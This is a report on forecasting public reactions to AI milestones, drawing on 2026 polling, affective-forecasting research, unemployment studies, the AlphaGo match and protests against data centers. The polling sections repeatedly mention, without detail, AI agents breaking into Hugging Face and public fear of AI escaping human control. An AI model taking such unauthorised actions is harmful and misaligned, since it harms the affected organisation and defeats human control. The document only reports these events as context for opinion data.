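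More specific beliefs also changed. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, that share rose by three points while general concern fell by nine. This group evidently did not treat expected job losses as a reason to be more concerned overall, so it is risky to predict one of these measures from the other.

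### The break-ins and Astra

The summer of 2026 was close to a natural test. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown. Ideally, pollsters would have asked the same question shortly before July and again in late September.

Quinnipiac University came closest. It asks whether AI will do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in people's "day-to-day life".

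| Published | More harm | More good |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| 30 March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| 30 September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

Quinnipiac University describes the September result as "little changed" from March. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the March poll had 1,397 respondents. If the September poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the difference is at least 3.7 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly six points to a rise of nearly two. This makes a five-point rise unlikely and practically rules out another jump like Pew's in 2023.

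The entire nine-point rise since April 2025 came before both the break-ins and Astra. Without the March reading, it would look like a reaction to them.

The wording may also have missed what people were reacting to. Someone who fears that AI agents will escape human control may still expect AI to be useful in daily life. In the September poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That question would have been a better measure of the reaction, but there is no matching figure from before July.

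The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. With 1,277 respondents, a three-point change is within the margin of error, and the August poll cannot serve as a baseline for the July break-ins because it came after them. Low awareness is probably not why opinion moved so little, since 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

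YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a similar gap developing over three years. The share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. But two readings three years apart cannot show whether the summer's events contributed to this split.

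Together, the Pew and Quinnipiac series contain six intervals between readings with the same wording. The national figure moved by 14 points in 2023, by 11 between April 2025 and March 2026, and by two points or less in the other four intervals. This is a very small sample, and the intervals vary in length and some overlap. Still, they suggest that opinion about AI can be stable for years and then change quite a lot over several months, without an obvious link to any one milestone.

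### Polling every day

It would be better to recruit a large panel and randomly assign each member a day to answer, so that a new random group is polled every day. The people questioned before a milestone would then be comparable with those questioned after it. The pollster would estimate the trend from the preceding months, extend it past the milestone, and measure how far the new answers depart from it. Later answers would show whether the change lasted.

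Pollsters could also ask whether people had heard of the milestone, since a change in opinion among those who had not must have some other cause. They could also ask about something the milestone should not affect, such as nuclear power. If opinions of AI and nuclear power fall on the same day, the national mood has probably changed.

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026), by the same sociologist, describes a small working version. Since 18 April 2024, an automated system has recruited 11 Americans a day through Prolific and asked how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". It pays each person $0.30, so the survey costs less than $5 a day. Answers range from −3 to +3, and anyone can download them.

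By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. Jones gives these averages margins of about 0.05, which seems too narrow. His comparison of men and women implies a spread of about 1.6 points in the answers, which with 330 people gives a margin closer to 0.18, though the decline is clear with either margin.

Jones also used the daily data to date a change in the trend. Support rose until about 18 April 2025 and then began to fall by nearly one point a year. The standard error on this date is 19 days, so the turn could have come at almost any time from mid-March to late May. A yearly poll would date the turn much less precisely, but many things happened in those ten weeks, and the data cannot show which of them, if any, contributed to the change.

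Some of Jones' other results suggest that opinion also shifts for reasons other than AI capability. Republicans became more supportive than Democrats in December 2024, the month after the presidential election. People also increasingly mentioned water or electricity when explaining their answers. A forecaster studying a milestone during either shift could easily have mistaken the effect of the election or of utility bills for an effect of AI progress.

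Eleven people a day is too few to measure the reaction to one event. Comparing the two weeks before a milestone with the two weeks after would give 154 people on each side and a margin of error of about 0.36 on Jones' scale, which is more than four months of the recent decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change on a yes-or-no question, a pollster needs about 1,570 people on each side, or 112 a day for two weeks. Polling that many people every day would cost about $16,000 a year at Jones' prices. A sample that represents the country better than Prolific would cost more, but it would still be cheap compared with the sums that depend on public reactions to AI.

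Jones also extended the recent trend to forecast average support of +0.01 in December 2026, which can serve as a baseline. A result well below that would suggest that something during the year had sped up the decline. One close to it would suggest that the break-ins and Astra made little lasting difference to this measure, unless something else offset their effects.

### Asking a language model instead

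Some researchers save money by replacing human respondents with a language model. They describe a person to the model, for example by age, education and party, and ask it to answer as that person would. A forecaster could repeat this with thousands of descriptions to simulate a national reaction to a milestone that has not happened yet.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al., 2024) tested the method on 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated the participants, and the correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85. The correlation was about as high for unpublished experiments whose results could not have been in the model's training data.

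Predictions can be highly correlated with the real effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages change opinion by one, two and three points and a model predicts six, twelve and eighteen, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is six times the true effect. GPT-4 tended to exaggerate the effects. A forecaster can use such a model to predict which of several announcements will alarm people most, but should not rely on it for the number of points by which opinion will change.

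*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a more demanding test. The researchers used a language model and detailed earlier survey answers to build a "digital twin" of each member of an American panel, then gave 19 new studies to both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged only about 0.2. The extra personal detail helped the twins reproduce some differences between people, but did not much improve predictions of the average answer. The twins were more accurate for educated, well-paid and politically moderate people.

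The twins' answers varied less than those of the people they simulated, which is a particular problem for forecasting reactions to AI. Protests, severe distress and new religious groups involve small minorities with unusual responses. A simulation that understates variation could get the national average roughly right and miss these people entirely.

Milestones are also harder to simulate than the experiments in these tests. A survey experiment shows everyone a fixed text, whereas the effect of a milestone depends on who hears about it, what their friends think of it and what happens the following week. The model learned from text written before the event, including many stories in which people panic about machines. Its developer may also have trained it to talk about AI in a particular way, which could affect its answers on this subject more than on most others.

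A forecaster who wants to use simulated respondents should first test them on AI questions with known answers. Using a model whose training ended before the results came out, they could simulate Menon and Zhang's four groups, or the change in Quinnipiac's figures from March to September 2026. If the simulated public becomes much more alarmed on reading "2026" than "2060", or turns sharply against AI between March and September, the forecaster should give little weight to its reaction to an imagined AGI.

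## Forecasting anxiety, distress and loss of purpose

A forecast of "anxiety about AI" could refer to any of several different responses. Suppose three translators hear that an AI system now translates novels as well as they do. One tells a pollster she is worried, then has an ordinary week. Another cannot sleep or concentrate for two months. The third sleeps well and still has work, but no longer sees the point of a skill that took him twenty years to learn.

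The worry people report in a poll comes from thinking about a danger and may end when they stop thinking about it. Clinical distress means symptoms, such as those of depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), that are bad enough to disrupt sleep, work or relationships. It more often follows a loss or danger that affects the person directly. Loss of status or purpose comes from a change in what a person's abilities are worth, and can last for years even if the person feels no fear. Some chatbot users have developed delusions, a few with religious content, but these come from long conversations with a chatbot, not from news about a milestone.

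### From news to fear

People fear some hazards far more than their death tolls would suggest. The psychologist Paul Slovic explained why in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and how well science understands the danger. Two dimensions captured most of the differences. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Dread better predicted how risky lay people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

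An AI system that escapes human control would score high on both of Slovic's dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, unlike a spelling checker. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* adds that people fear a danger more if it kills many people at once than if it kills a larger number one at a time. An AI-caused disaster should therefore frighten people more than the same number of deaths spread over a year of bad medical advice. Using AI makes it more familiar but doesn't necessarily reduce dread, which may be partly why Pew's measure of concern levelled off after 2023 but did not fall. Slovic's dimensions describe hazards, so they are of little use for predicting how long fear lasts or which people feel it.

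After noticing a danger, people judge whether it threatens them personally and whether they can do anything about it, a process psychologists call appraisal. They often decide that a distant or general threat won't affect them, which is consistent with Menon and Zhang's finding that forecasts of automation raised worry about job loss only modestly. People who feel threatened may retrain or save money if they think they can act, but if they feel helpless they may become distressed or stop thinking about the problem. Many Americans who were calm about the atomic bomb in 1946 said they didn't worry because they could do nothing about it. Lack of control can thus make people dread a hazard more when they think about it, but also give them a reason not to think about it, so a more uncontrollable AI will not necessarily cause more daily worry.

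Fear also weakens through habituation, when people repeatedly meet the same alarming signal and nothing bad happens to them. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, describe a related process for surprising events that matter to a person. People notice the event, react emotionally, look for an explanation, and then adapt, because explaining the event makes it seem more normal and inevitable than it was. Someone astonished by an AI system's mathematical proof may decide within a month that computers were always going to be good at mathematics. Neither process works well if the harm continues, as it does for a worker whose colleagues lose their jobs every few months.

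### Predicted and actual feelings

People seldom foresee how well they will adapt, so they overestimate how much events will affect their happiness. This error is called the impact bias. The clearest test was at a university that assigned students to dormitories at random. Before the assignment, students predicted on a seven-point scale how happy they would be a year later in a desirable dormitory and in an undesirable one. They expected a large difference, but a year later those in desirable and undesirable dormitories were almost equally happy. The assignment was random, so this was not because cheerful people had ended up in the worse dormitories.

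Wilson and Gilbert give two main causes for the bias. One is focalism, in which people imagine the event and forget everything else that will be on their minds. Asking them to think about those other things first makes their predictions more moderate, and pollsters could do this before asking how people would feel about AGI. The other cause is that people do not notice themselves rationalising bad news, so they do not expect to do it. In one experiment, participants were less upset by an unflattering personality assessment from a computer than by one from a clinician, since they could tell themselves that computers make mistakes. This rationalisation will become less convincing as AI improves.

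A study of university teachers comes closer to the loss of professional status. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked 33 assistant professors how happy they would be if their university denied them tenure, a permanent post. The professors predicted an average happiness of 3.42 out of 7 for the first five years. Former colleagues who had been denied tenure in the past five years reported 4.71. However, there were only seven of them, and people who cared least about tenure may have been the most likely to be denied it. The predictions for six to ten years after a denial were about right.

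Researchers dispute the size of the impact bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and argued that people predict their feelings about an event itself quite well, but are less accurate when predicting their general mood some time later. Wilson and Gilbert rejected this in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), arguing that the meta-analysis had omitted and miscoded studies. Levine and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they made the suggested corrections.

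A study of feelings about the attacks of 11 September 2001 provides some support for Levine's side. Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016), in *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, analysed surveys of 202 American adults in 2001, 2002, 2004 and 2011. Each time, people rated their feelings about the attacks from 1 to 5 and predicted the ratings they would give at about the time of the next survey. On average, they underestimated their negative feelings by 0.13 points after one year and overestimated them by 0.16 after seven. They also correctly expected anger to outlast fear. The sample is not representative, since only about a tenth of the original participants completed all four surveys, and people were predicting their feelings about something that had already happened.

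If this distinction is right, people's guesses about how angry they will be at AI companies next year deserve more trust than their guesses about whether AGI will make them miserable. The second kind is more common in debates about AI, and such guesses probably overestimate how miserable people will be.

### Fear of obsolescence

The best long-running survey series on personal worry about technology comes from Gallup, which asks American workers whether they worry that technology will soon make their jobs obsolete. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that the share who worry rose seven points in a year to a record 27%.

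| Year | Workers who worry that their job will become obsolete |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 13% |
| 2021 | 15% |
| 2023 | 22% |
| 2025 | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% |

Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that the share of workers with this fear stayed between 13% and 17% from 2017 to 2021. Among college graduates, it rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT, and reached 25% in 2026. dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* reports that 34% of workers under 45 were worried, compared with 19% of older workers. The two age groups had been about equally worried in 2017 and 2018.

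Worries about layoffs, shorter hours and lower pay hardly changed in the past year, so a general fear of recession does not explain the increase. The increase also has no obvious link to a single milestone. Gallup conducted the survey from 3 to 24 August, after the Hugging Face break-in but before the release of Astra, and a year after the previous one.

Worry is also much more common than a firm expectation of losing one's job. LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement* reports that in a separate Gallup survey from February 2026, 18% of workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. In most of Gallup's surveys since 2023, only about 3% to 4% have called it very likely. But nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next decade.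 Most people apparently expect the losses to affect others, so a forecaster who uses the national expectation to measure personal fear will greatly overestimate that fear.

Exposure to AI at work seems to affect how much people worry about losing their jobs. SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* reports that 23% of workers whose employer has adopted AI expect to lose their job. Gallup found that frequent users were more anxious about displacement, except under well-structured management, and that anxious workers had lower job satisfaction and more burnout. The burnout is not necessarily an effect of AI, since people who are already burnt out may worry more about everything. In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, trying AI did not make people feel more at risk, but briefly using a chatbot is different from watching one do part of your job for months.

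### When the job goes

Losing a job harms mental health much more than worrying about losing it. In *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009), Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of employed people. Part of this gap exists because people with such problems lose jobs more often and take longer to find new ones. But the studies that followed people over time also found that their mental health worsened after they lost work and improved after they found it.

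Recovery from unemployment is often incomplete. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas, Andrew Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. Satisfaction dropped sharply when people lost their jobs and then rose again, but on average it did not return to its old level, even among those who found another job. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly the next time. Forecasters therefore should not apply the impact bias to unemployment without adjustment. The professors who missed tenure may have recovered better because many could continue the same kind of work elsewhere, which a translator could not do if the whole occupation disappeared.

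This harm may barely show up in a national poll. Suppose AI eliminates 2% of American jobs, or about 3.2 million, and the rate of psychological problems among the people who held them rises from 16% to 34%. About 580,000 more people would have psychological problems, but the rate across the whole workforce would rise by only 0.02 × 18 = 0.36 percentage points, which is too small a change for ordinary polls to detect. Meanwhile, Gallup's 27% could easily rise to 35% without any increase in illness.

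### The months after a national shock

A disaster involving AI could cause clinical symptoms in people who lose nothing themselves. *Nationwide longitudinal study of psychological responses to September 11* (Silver et al., 2002) provides the best evidence on how long these would last. It surveyed a random sample of American adults within about three weeks of the attacks, then followed people outside New York City. Two months after the attacks, 17% reported attack-related symptoms of post-traumatic stress. By six months, the share had fallen to 5.8%.

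If the decline was steady in proportional terms, the rate halved about every two and a half months:

4 × ln 2 / ln(17 / 5.8) ≈ 2.6 months.

Two measurements cannot show whether it kept falling at that rate, and a symptom questionnaire is not a diagnosis. But researchers saw a similar decline much closer to the attacks. Psychiatric News reported that four months afterwards, rates of PTSD and depression in the surveyed areas of Manhattan were about 66% and 60% lower than in the first survey there.

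Not everyone with direct exposure recovered this way. *Investigating the impact of terrorist attacks on the mental health of emergency responders*, a review, covers a study that followed 4,035 police officers from three to eight years after the attacks. About 78% had few or no symptoms throughout and 8.4% improved, but 8.5% got worse and 5.3% had chronic symptoms. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder among Survivors of the September 11, 2001 attacks*, another review, reports that among 45 people who had been in or near the towers, the average symptom score hardly changed between seven months after the attacks and a follow-up 15 months later.

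These figures are best treated as an upper range for AI. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and millions watched on television. A break-in at a software company or a chatbot's strange behaviour should produce far fewer symptoms, perhaps too few for a survey to detect. A long series of AI-assisted attacks could be worse than 11 September in one respect, because people cannot begin to recover while they are waiting for the next attack.

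The belief that life has changed can last much longer than symptoms of distress. Gallup (2026) found that 64% of Americans thought the September 11 attacks had permanently changed the way they live, up from 50% in 2007. Similarly, many people who feel well could still say decades later that AGI "changed everything".

### Chess and Go

Chess and Go players are the closest observed cases of experts whom machines have overtaken at what they do best. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov was furious, suspected human interference and demanded a rematch, which IBM refused. Yet he remained the world's top-rated player until he retired in 2005, and professional chess has continued since. Players now train with programs that no human can beat, and audiences still prefer to watch people.

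Computers did not beat a top Go player until March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Lee was among the best players of his generation and had predicted a comfortable win. The match was a national event in South Korea, where Go has professional leagues and wide television coverage. As the US government had after Sputnik, the South Korean government responded to a symbolic defeat with new funding. Within days of the last game, it announced about one trillion won (some $860 million) of AI investment over five years, and President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

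Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was now "an entity that cannot be defeated". This is the clearest statement by a top professional that AI took away the point of his work. He said this more than three years after the match, so a measurement of his reaction in April 2016 would have missed it. AI may not have been the only reason he retired, since he had also been in a long dispute with South Korea's Go association, and players in their mid-thirties often decline.

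Most professional Go players kept playing after AlphaGo. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues used a modern Go program to compare 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 with the best alternatives. The quality of moves had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo, and players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the programs' openings. Better play also doesn't show that players were happier, since someone can study hard out of fear of falling behind.

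Chess and Go are also unusually favourable cases because spectators pay to see two people compete, so a stronger machine does not remove the demand for human players. By contrast, someone who needs a contract translated may not care who did it. The two games therefore suggest that people can keep a sense of purpose after machines surpass them, provided that others still value their taking part, but they are weak evidence about what happens when others no longer do.

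### Who worries most

People differ widely in how they respond to AI, and averages don't show this. An early study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American residents on Prolific in June 2023, half of them after they had used a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most participants rejected statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were more neurotic (prone to negative emotions) or lonelier viewed AI's large-scale effects less favourably. Those with higher self-esteem, better social skills, more agreeable personalities or more familiarity with technology viewed them more favourably.

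Forecasters should no longer use the 2023 finding that few people fear catastrophe as a baseline. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, most Americans were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, although saying one is "somewhat concerned" takes less conviction than agreeing with the 2023 statement that AI "will take over the world". The 2023 sample also came from Prolific, whose members talk to AI far more than other Americans do.

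The link with personality is more likely to last, because it fits what happened after 11 September. In the surveys by Silver and colleagues, people with an earlier diagnosis of depression or an anxiety disorder had 1.84 times the odds of high post-traumatic stress. If someone without such a diagnosis had a 17% chance of high stress, a similar person with one would have about a 27% chance. People who had separated from a spouse, and people who gave up on coping soon after the attacks, also had more symptoms. Neither study shows that personality or past illness caused the reaction, but they suggest that distress after an AI milestone will be concentrated among people who were already vulnerable. They also suggest that loneliness and past illness may predict distress better than opinions about AI.

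### Brief worry and lasting distress

The table gives the most likely pattern for five kinds of milestone. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above and on the assumption that people hear about the event.

| Milestone | Worry in polls | Clinical distress | Loss of status or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record test score or an announcement of AGI | Small and brief | Rare | Mainly among experts in the field |
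| An AI break-in without casualties | Brief, but can return with each incident | Rare | Little |
| A single AI-assisted attack with many deaths | Widespread for months | Common at first, then falling quickly except among survivors and the bereaved | Little |
| AI surpasses a respected profession, but the jobs remain | Lasting within the profession | Uncommon | Possible for years, and may appear late |
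| Large layoffs that people attribute to AI | Lasting until hiring recovers | Lasting for many who lose work | Lasting, especially if the occupation disappears |

The row on layoffs has the strongest support, because researchers have followed thousands of unemployed people for years. Its forecast could still be too pessimistic if governments replaced the lost income and unemployment became common enough to be less shameful. The row on surpassed professions has the weakest support, since it relies on two games and a few famous players. If surveys found that programmers or mathematicians were still as satisfied several years after AI had clearly overtaken them, the risk of lost purpose would look much smaller.

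Forecasters could start such surveys now by recruiting people in exposed occupations before the milestone and asking about their symptoms, their satisfaction and whether their work feels worthwhile. They would repeat the questions two, six and twelve months after the milestone, then yearly for at least five years, because Lee Sedol retired more than three years after losing to AlphaGo.

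## Forecasting protest, political opposition and violence

Very few of the people who oppose something protest against it. In March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* (Shah, 2026) reports that opponents held 142 protests in 42 states on 18 July. If average attendance was 500, a number chosen only for illustration, 71,000 people took part, or about one in every 2,700 opponents. Knowing what gets this small minority to act helps in forecasting protest.

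### From dislike to action

To protest, people usually need a grievance that affects them, a target they can reach, someone to organise them, reason to think others will join, and a moment when officials might give way.

Shah describes how this happened in Coweta County, Georgia. At the start of 2025, a resident called Laura Beth read that a developer wanted to build a data center of more than 4.9 million square feet behind her home. She did not know whom to contact, so she started a Facebook group called "Stop Project Sail". More than 8,000 people joined it, and they organised petitions, yard signs and a legal challenge. The project needed approval from a county board, which gave opponents a specific decision to influence, but the board approved it by three votes to two.

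Some grievances mobilise people much better than others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and human extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers want to mobilise the public, and it is much easier to say in a survey that one would act than to act. Still, their results suggest that an AI system that puts people out of work would draw more protesters than one that only brings superintelligence closer.

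Data centers are also an easier target than AI models. *The Week*'s "Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?" cites Lila Shroff of *The Atlantic*, who observed that opponents may not be able to stop Anthropic from distributing its Claude model but can object to new construction at a city council meeting.

### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why two equally angry crowds can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

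Suppose ten neighbours are deciding whether to speak against a data center at a public meeting, and each will sign up once a certain number of the others have. Their thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 signs up first, which persuades the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have signed up. On another street, the thresholds are the same except that nobody has a threshold of 1 and two people have a threshold of 2. One person signs up there and nobody follows. The average threshold is 4.5 on the first street and 4.6 on the second, so a poll would show almost no difference between them.

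More generally, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below x, where x is the share already taking part. Starting from nobody, participation grows until it reaches the lowest x at which

F(x) = x.

A small change in F can remove that stopping point and let participation jump to a much higher one. Herd's prediction of a sudden turn in attitudes to AI relies on a similar process. A milestone could start this jump by lowering people's thresholds or by revealing how many others already agree.

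The model is hard to use for predicting a particular protest, because nobody can observe people's thresholds for joining in advance and people respond more to their friends than to the total number of protesters. Forecasters should therefore avoid very confident predictions about any one town. The number of protests across hundreds of towns is more predictable, because surprises in different places partly cancel out.

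### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that the public and officials learn about at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland argued that such events do most to change policy when organised groups are ready to use them. Congress had debated liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

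A record test score is a poor focusing event because it harms nobody. A deadly accident involving an AI system would be an effective one, especially now that groups campaigning for regulation have money and have already drafted laws. But the movement against data centers grew without a national disaster. Each application to build one next to people's homes is a small focusing event, with a known date, a map and a public hearing. A list of planned sites may therefore predict protests against data centers better than any measure of AI capability.

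### The data-center movement of 2026

Opposition to nearby data centers grew much faster than general concern about AI. In polls for the news site Heatmap, it rose from 42% in September 2025 to 51% in February 2026 and 71% in May, according to News Ghana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers*. Answers to Pew's and Quinnipiac's broader questions about AI changed much less over overlapping periods.

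Shah reports that local opposition also helped delay or cancel 75 major construction projects worth more than $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it's starting to turn violent*, reports 20 projects worth $98 billion for April to June 2025. If both counts used the same rules, the number of affected projects nearly quadrupled, but their total value rose by only about a third.

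The Week's *The data center backlash* (2026) describes the same 75 projects as "blocked or canceled". The difference matters because a delayed data center may open a year later. Counts of local bans vary even more. Shah cites a count of more than 300 cities, towns and counties with bans or temporary pauses by July, while The Week found one permanent ban and at least 67 temporary ones. A forecast that "at least 200 places will have restrictions by the end of July" could have been right or wrong depending on which count was used.

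On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a slightly different count of 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

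Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the successful measures as bans or halts to all planned facilities, but many were narrower. National Law Review found that some were 180-day pauses and that the most common approach was to limit electrical demand, typically to 25 megawatts. A large AI data center can use about a gigawatt, 40 times as much, so such a limit excludes the largest sites but allows small ones.

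A typical American town would also be less likely to vote for restrictions than the 40 victories suggest. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so they appeared where opponents had already organised. Mother Jones reports that 77% of voters in these places chose restrictions. In a statewide poll cited by FOX 2 Detroit, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centers in their communities. That figure is probably a better starting point for forecasting the vote in a randomly chosen Ohio town.

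### AI in the midterms

The Week reports that Stuart Adams, president of Utah's state senate, and two local commissioners lost Republican primaries after helping to approve a 62-square-mile data center site. Primaries are a fairly good test of whether voters punish support for data centers because party loyalty cannot explain the result, but all three defeats concerned the same project.

The November results are harder to interpret because many Democratic candidates would have done well without mentioning AI. The party won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. In Texas, the party's candidate, Gina Hinojosa, unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium on data centers. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by 50% to 45.1% after calling him "the face of data centers" in an advertisement.

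A forecaster could compare Democrats who campaigned against data centers with Democrats in similar districts who did not. If the first group gained eight points on the previous election and the second gained six, campaigning on the issue might have added about two points. That estimate could be too high, since candidates choose issues that are already popular in their districts.

The election records of groups that spent money on AI policy are hard to interpret without such a comparison. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) covers two of them. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has funding from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because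 it backed many candidates in safe seats. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election.

Money also did not consistently decide primaries. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI regulation law, lost a Democratic congressional primary in June, although Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million to oppose him.

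AI seems to have mattered more to voters than the pre-election issue rankings suggested. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. In July, when Pew asked people to name one issue in their own words, fewer than 4% named AI. But the exit poll asked voters about AI by name and combined it with data centers, so it cannot show how many would have named AI unprompted.

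### Is the opposition about AI?

People could oppose data centers because they dislike AI or because they worry about land, water and electricity bills. A forecaster needs to know how much opposition comes from each, since a milestone is likely to directly affect only the opposition that comes from disliking AI.

In April, Gallup asked data center opponents to explain their position in their own words. Half mentioned excessive use of resources, including water (18%) and energy (18%). Another 16% mentioned pollution. About one in five mentioned traffic, land use or other effects on local life, and about as many mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining responses were concerns about AI. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* likewise attributes the protests to local effects rather than anti-AI sentiment.

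In June, the consultancy Milltown Partners found that only 8% of data-center opponents lived near a facility and 63% had a negative view of AI, according to The Week. The Week infers that opposition to data centers is partly opposition to AI and the technology industry.

The 8% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Few Americans may live near a data center, in which case few opponents would either, whatever their motives. People also oppose projects before they are built, so some opponents may live near a proposed data center rather than an existing one. The figure would be more informative alongside the share of supporters who live near a data center.

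Among opponents of data centers, 63% reported a negative view of AI, compared with 46% of voters in a March NBC News poll that Nolan cites. Opponents are therefore probably more hostile to AI than average, but 37% of them did not report a negative view. Since Gallup found that 71% of adults oppose a local data center, this suggests that roughly a quarter of adults oppose one without disliking AI.

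People who oppose data centers may be more hostile to AI than their stated reasons suggest. A planning board can reject a data center because of its water use, but probably not because its computers might replace accountants, so opponents learn to talk about water. Local effects still look like the larger cause of opposition, but dislike of AI seems to make more people willing to fight and give them allies elsewhere.

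A survey experiment could estimate more directly how much of the opposition is about AI. Pollsters would describe a building of the same size, noise, water use and effect on bills to everyone, but tell one random group that it was for AI, another that it stored medical records and photographs, and a third that it was a factory. The difference in opposition between the AI and storage groups would estimate the effect of AI itself.

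### Threshing machines

The best quantitative evidence on technology and unrest comes from the Swing riots in England. Farm labourers relied on hand threshing for winter work, and threshing machines took much of it away. From August 1830, labourers broke machines, burned property and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used farm advertisements in newspapers from the decades before the riots to find where threshing machines were in use. They compared these places with the locations of nearly 3,000 incidents between 1830 and 1832. About 26% of parishes with an advertised machine had a riot, compared with about 14% of those without one.

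Farms with threshing machines could have differed in other ways, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Heavy soil suited wheat, which made the machines more useful, and landowners did not choose their soil based on the risk of riots. Parishes where soil favoured the machines had more unrest. This is evidence that the machines caused unrest if soil affected unrest only through them. That assumption is debatable, because wheat-growing areas may have had poorer labourers or less winter work even without the machines.

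Riots were less common where workers could find other jobs. Machines increased rioting more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private property, had already made labourers poorer. The same AI-related layoffs could therefore cause unrest in a town with one large employer but not in a city.

The machines nearly doubled the risk of a riot, but about three-quarters of the parishes with machines had none. A forecast of unrest wherever job losses are visible would therefore be wrong most of the time.

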